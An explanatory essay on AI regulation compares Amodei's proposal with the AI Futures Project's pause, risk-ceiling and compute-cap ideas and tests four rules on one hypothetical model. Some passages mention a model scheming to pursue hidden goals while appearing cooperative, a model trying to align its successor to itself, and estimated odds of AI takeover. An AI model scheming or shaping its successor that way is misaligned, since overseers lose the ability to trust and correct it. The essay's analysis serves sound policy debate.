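The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's proposal doesn't go far enough. Lifland supports the first three principles and agrees that the government should be able to block training, internal use and release. But he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first.

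Their disagreement depends largely on how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland would want many years. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A domestic law could therefore provide nearly as much time as Amodei hopes for, but Lifland's plan almost certainly needs other countries to take part.

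thezvi makes a different complaint about strength. The major companies already test their models before release, and thezvi wants to know what would force them to act on a bad result. The power to block a model is part of the answer, but it helps only if officials are willing to use it against a company that says its model is safe.

Critics in the industry have the opposite worry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the leading companies write those rules and keep everyone else out.

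Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they can't block models arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that this would avoid disputes, since the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a given model is acceptable. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

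The complaint about incumbents is partly right. Startups far from the frontier would be exempt, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly stressed the need to spare smaller companies. But a startup that caught up with the leaders would need evaluators, auditors and lawyers to comply with rules its rivals had helped to shape. Expensive paperwork is more likely than a speed limit to protect incumbents, because a speed limit mainly holds back the leaders.

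### Limiting the risk itself

Training, capability and release are all proxies for what regulators ultimately want to limit, the chance of a catastrophe. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested limiting that chance directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling.

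The group illustrated this with invented findings, in which assessors expect AI to take a year and a half, at full speed, to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at that speed, and think regulation could lower it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to a risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

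Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1 percent risk, the total is:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 percent

A monthly ceiling doesn't fix the total, though. If slower progress stretched the same period to 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and the total would rise to about 60 percent. To hold it at 40 percent, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.6 percent. The group expects risk to be lower in the early months, so the maximum for a single month would be higher than the average.

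Even the average, 1 percent a month, is very high by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and adds that companies might find even 1 percent extremely hard to achieve.

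A risk ceiling is attractive because companies could meet it without simply slowing down. For example, they might all switch to algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself could withdraw the model and fix the problem, while a compute cap would only make the company proceed more slowly. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. A risk ceiling gives companies a reason to work on all three, while a compute cap enforces only capability restraint.

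A regulator could instead require a safety case and let assessors accept or reject it. Assessors then wouldn't each have to estimate the risk numerically, but strong evidence of safety is hard to get. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* argues that, even under some very optimistic assumptions, bringing existential risk down to 0.25 percent would take further evidence that was 13 times as likely to appear if a company's AI was safe as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, evidence that strong would lower a risk of about 3.2 percent to 0.25 percent. The essay argues that such evidence would be hard to produce because a model might be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A company could therefore believe that its model was probably safe but have no way to become confident.

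Numerical estimates also have problems. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges people to examine the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk, and to trace how the catastrophe would happen. The method of combining estimates could also determine whether a company passes. If three assessors put its monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent, the company fails on the average, about 1.6 percent, but passes on the median, 0.5 percent.

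The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favorable results. It also notes that a short-term estimate can miss some effects of a company's work, such as how a stolen model would help competitors. A company that only has to keep next month's risk low has little reason to fund alignment research that might take years.

The group has since argued against relying on this approach for now, and Westover's post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, favored limits on inputs instead. Lifland cites that post to explain why he prefers compute caps to Amodei's fifth principle, which would require officials to judge whether safety had improved enough for a model's level of capability. A safety case requires much the same judgment.

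This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. In August the group called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needed more preparation than the alternatives. Assessors could start practicing now by publishing estimates that have no legal effect. If assessors of the same company disagreed by a factor of 20, as in the example above, governments would know they weren't ready to enforce a ceiling.

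### One model under four rules

Suppose a company starts training a model on day 0. On day 60 the unfinished model becomes able to run AI experiments with little supervision and to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, which puts it over the thresholds for both hazards. Training ends on day 90, and staff immediately start using the model for AI research. The company releases it on day 180.

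A training rule could require outside approval of the company's security before any large run. An onset rule could require the company to stop training when a test finds either ability, until it has secured the weights and only vetted staff have access. A waiting period could bar the model from AI research for 60 days after training. A release rule could require outside testers to try to defeat the safeguards before customers get the model.

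| Rule | When it takes effect | Automated AI research | Biological uplift | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Day 0 | Protects the weights but doesn't limit research use | Makes theft harder but doesn't control customers | Train a smaller model and add abilities by distillation |
| Onset | Day 60 at the earliest | Delays research use until protections are in place | Reduces theft and misuse by insiders | Test rarely or with little effort |
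| Waiting period | Days 90 to 150 | Limits it directly | No effect | Say that training ended earlier, or call the research safety work |
| Release | Day 180 | No effect | Limits misuse by customers | Keep the model private, or call a customer pilot a test |

The onset rule takes effect on day 60 only if the company tests the model that day. If it tests every 45 days, it will find the abilities on day 90, when training is already over. A thief could have copied the weights on day 75, before the rule applied. Only the training rule would have required good security by then.

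With the release rule alone, the company can use the model for AI research for 90 days before the rule applies. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company does 135 days' worth of work in that time. The waiting period reduces this to 105 days' worth, removing two-thirds of the gain, because the company works at its old speed for 60 days and at the higher speed for 30.

The company could recover some of that gain by declaring that training ended on day 60 and calling the last month fine-tuning. The wait would then end on day 120 instead of day 150, which would double the time available for faster research before release. Drafters could prevent this by restarting the wait after any update that made the model significantly more capable.

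Amodei's proposal would combine features of all four rules. The company would assess the model's risks on day 0, on day 90 and before release, and the government could block the model at any of these stages. With a 90-day wait, the company could start using the model to build its successor on day 180, the same day the public got access to the model.

Covering both points could also cause less delay than covering release alone. Suppose outsiders need 45 days to test the safeguards. If they start only when the company is ready to release the model, the release slips from day 180 to day 225. If they learn of the test result on day 60, they can prepare while training continues, start testing on day 90 and finish on day 135. The company then has 45 days to fix any problems and can still release the model on day 180, although the testers would need to retest the model if the company changed it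 substantially in the meantime.
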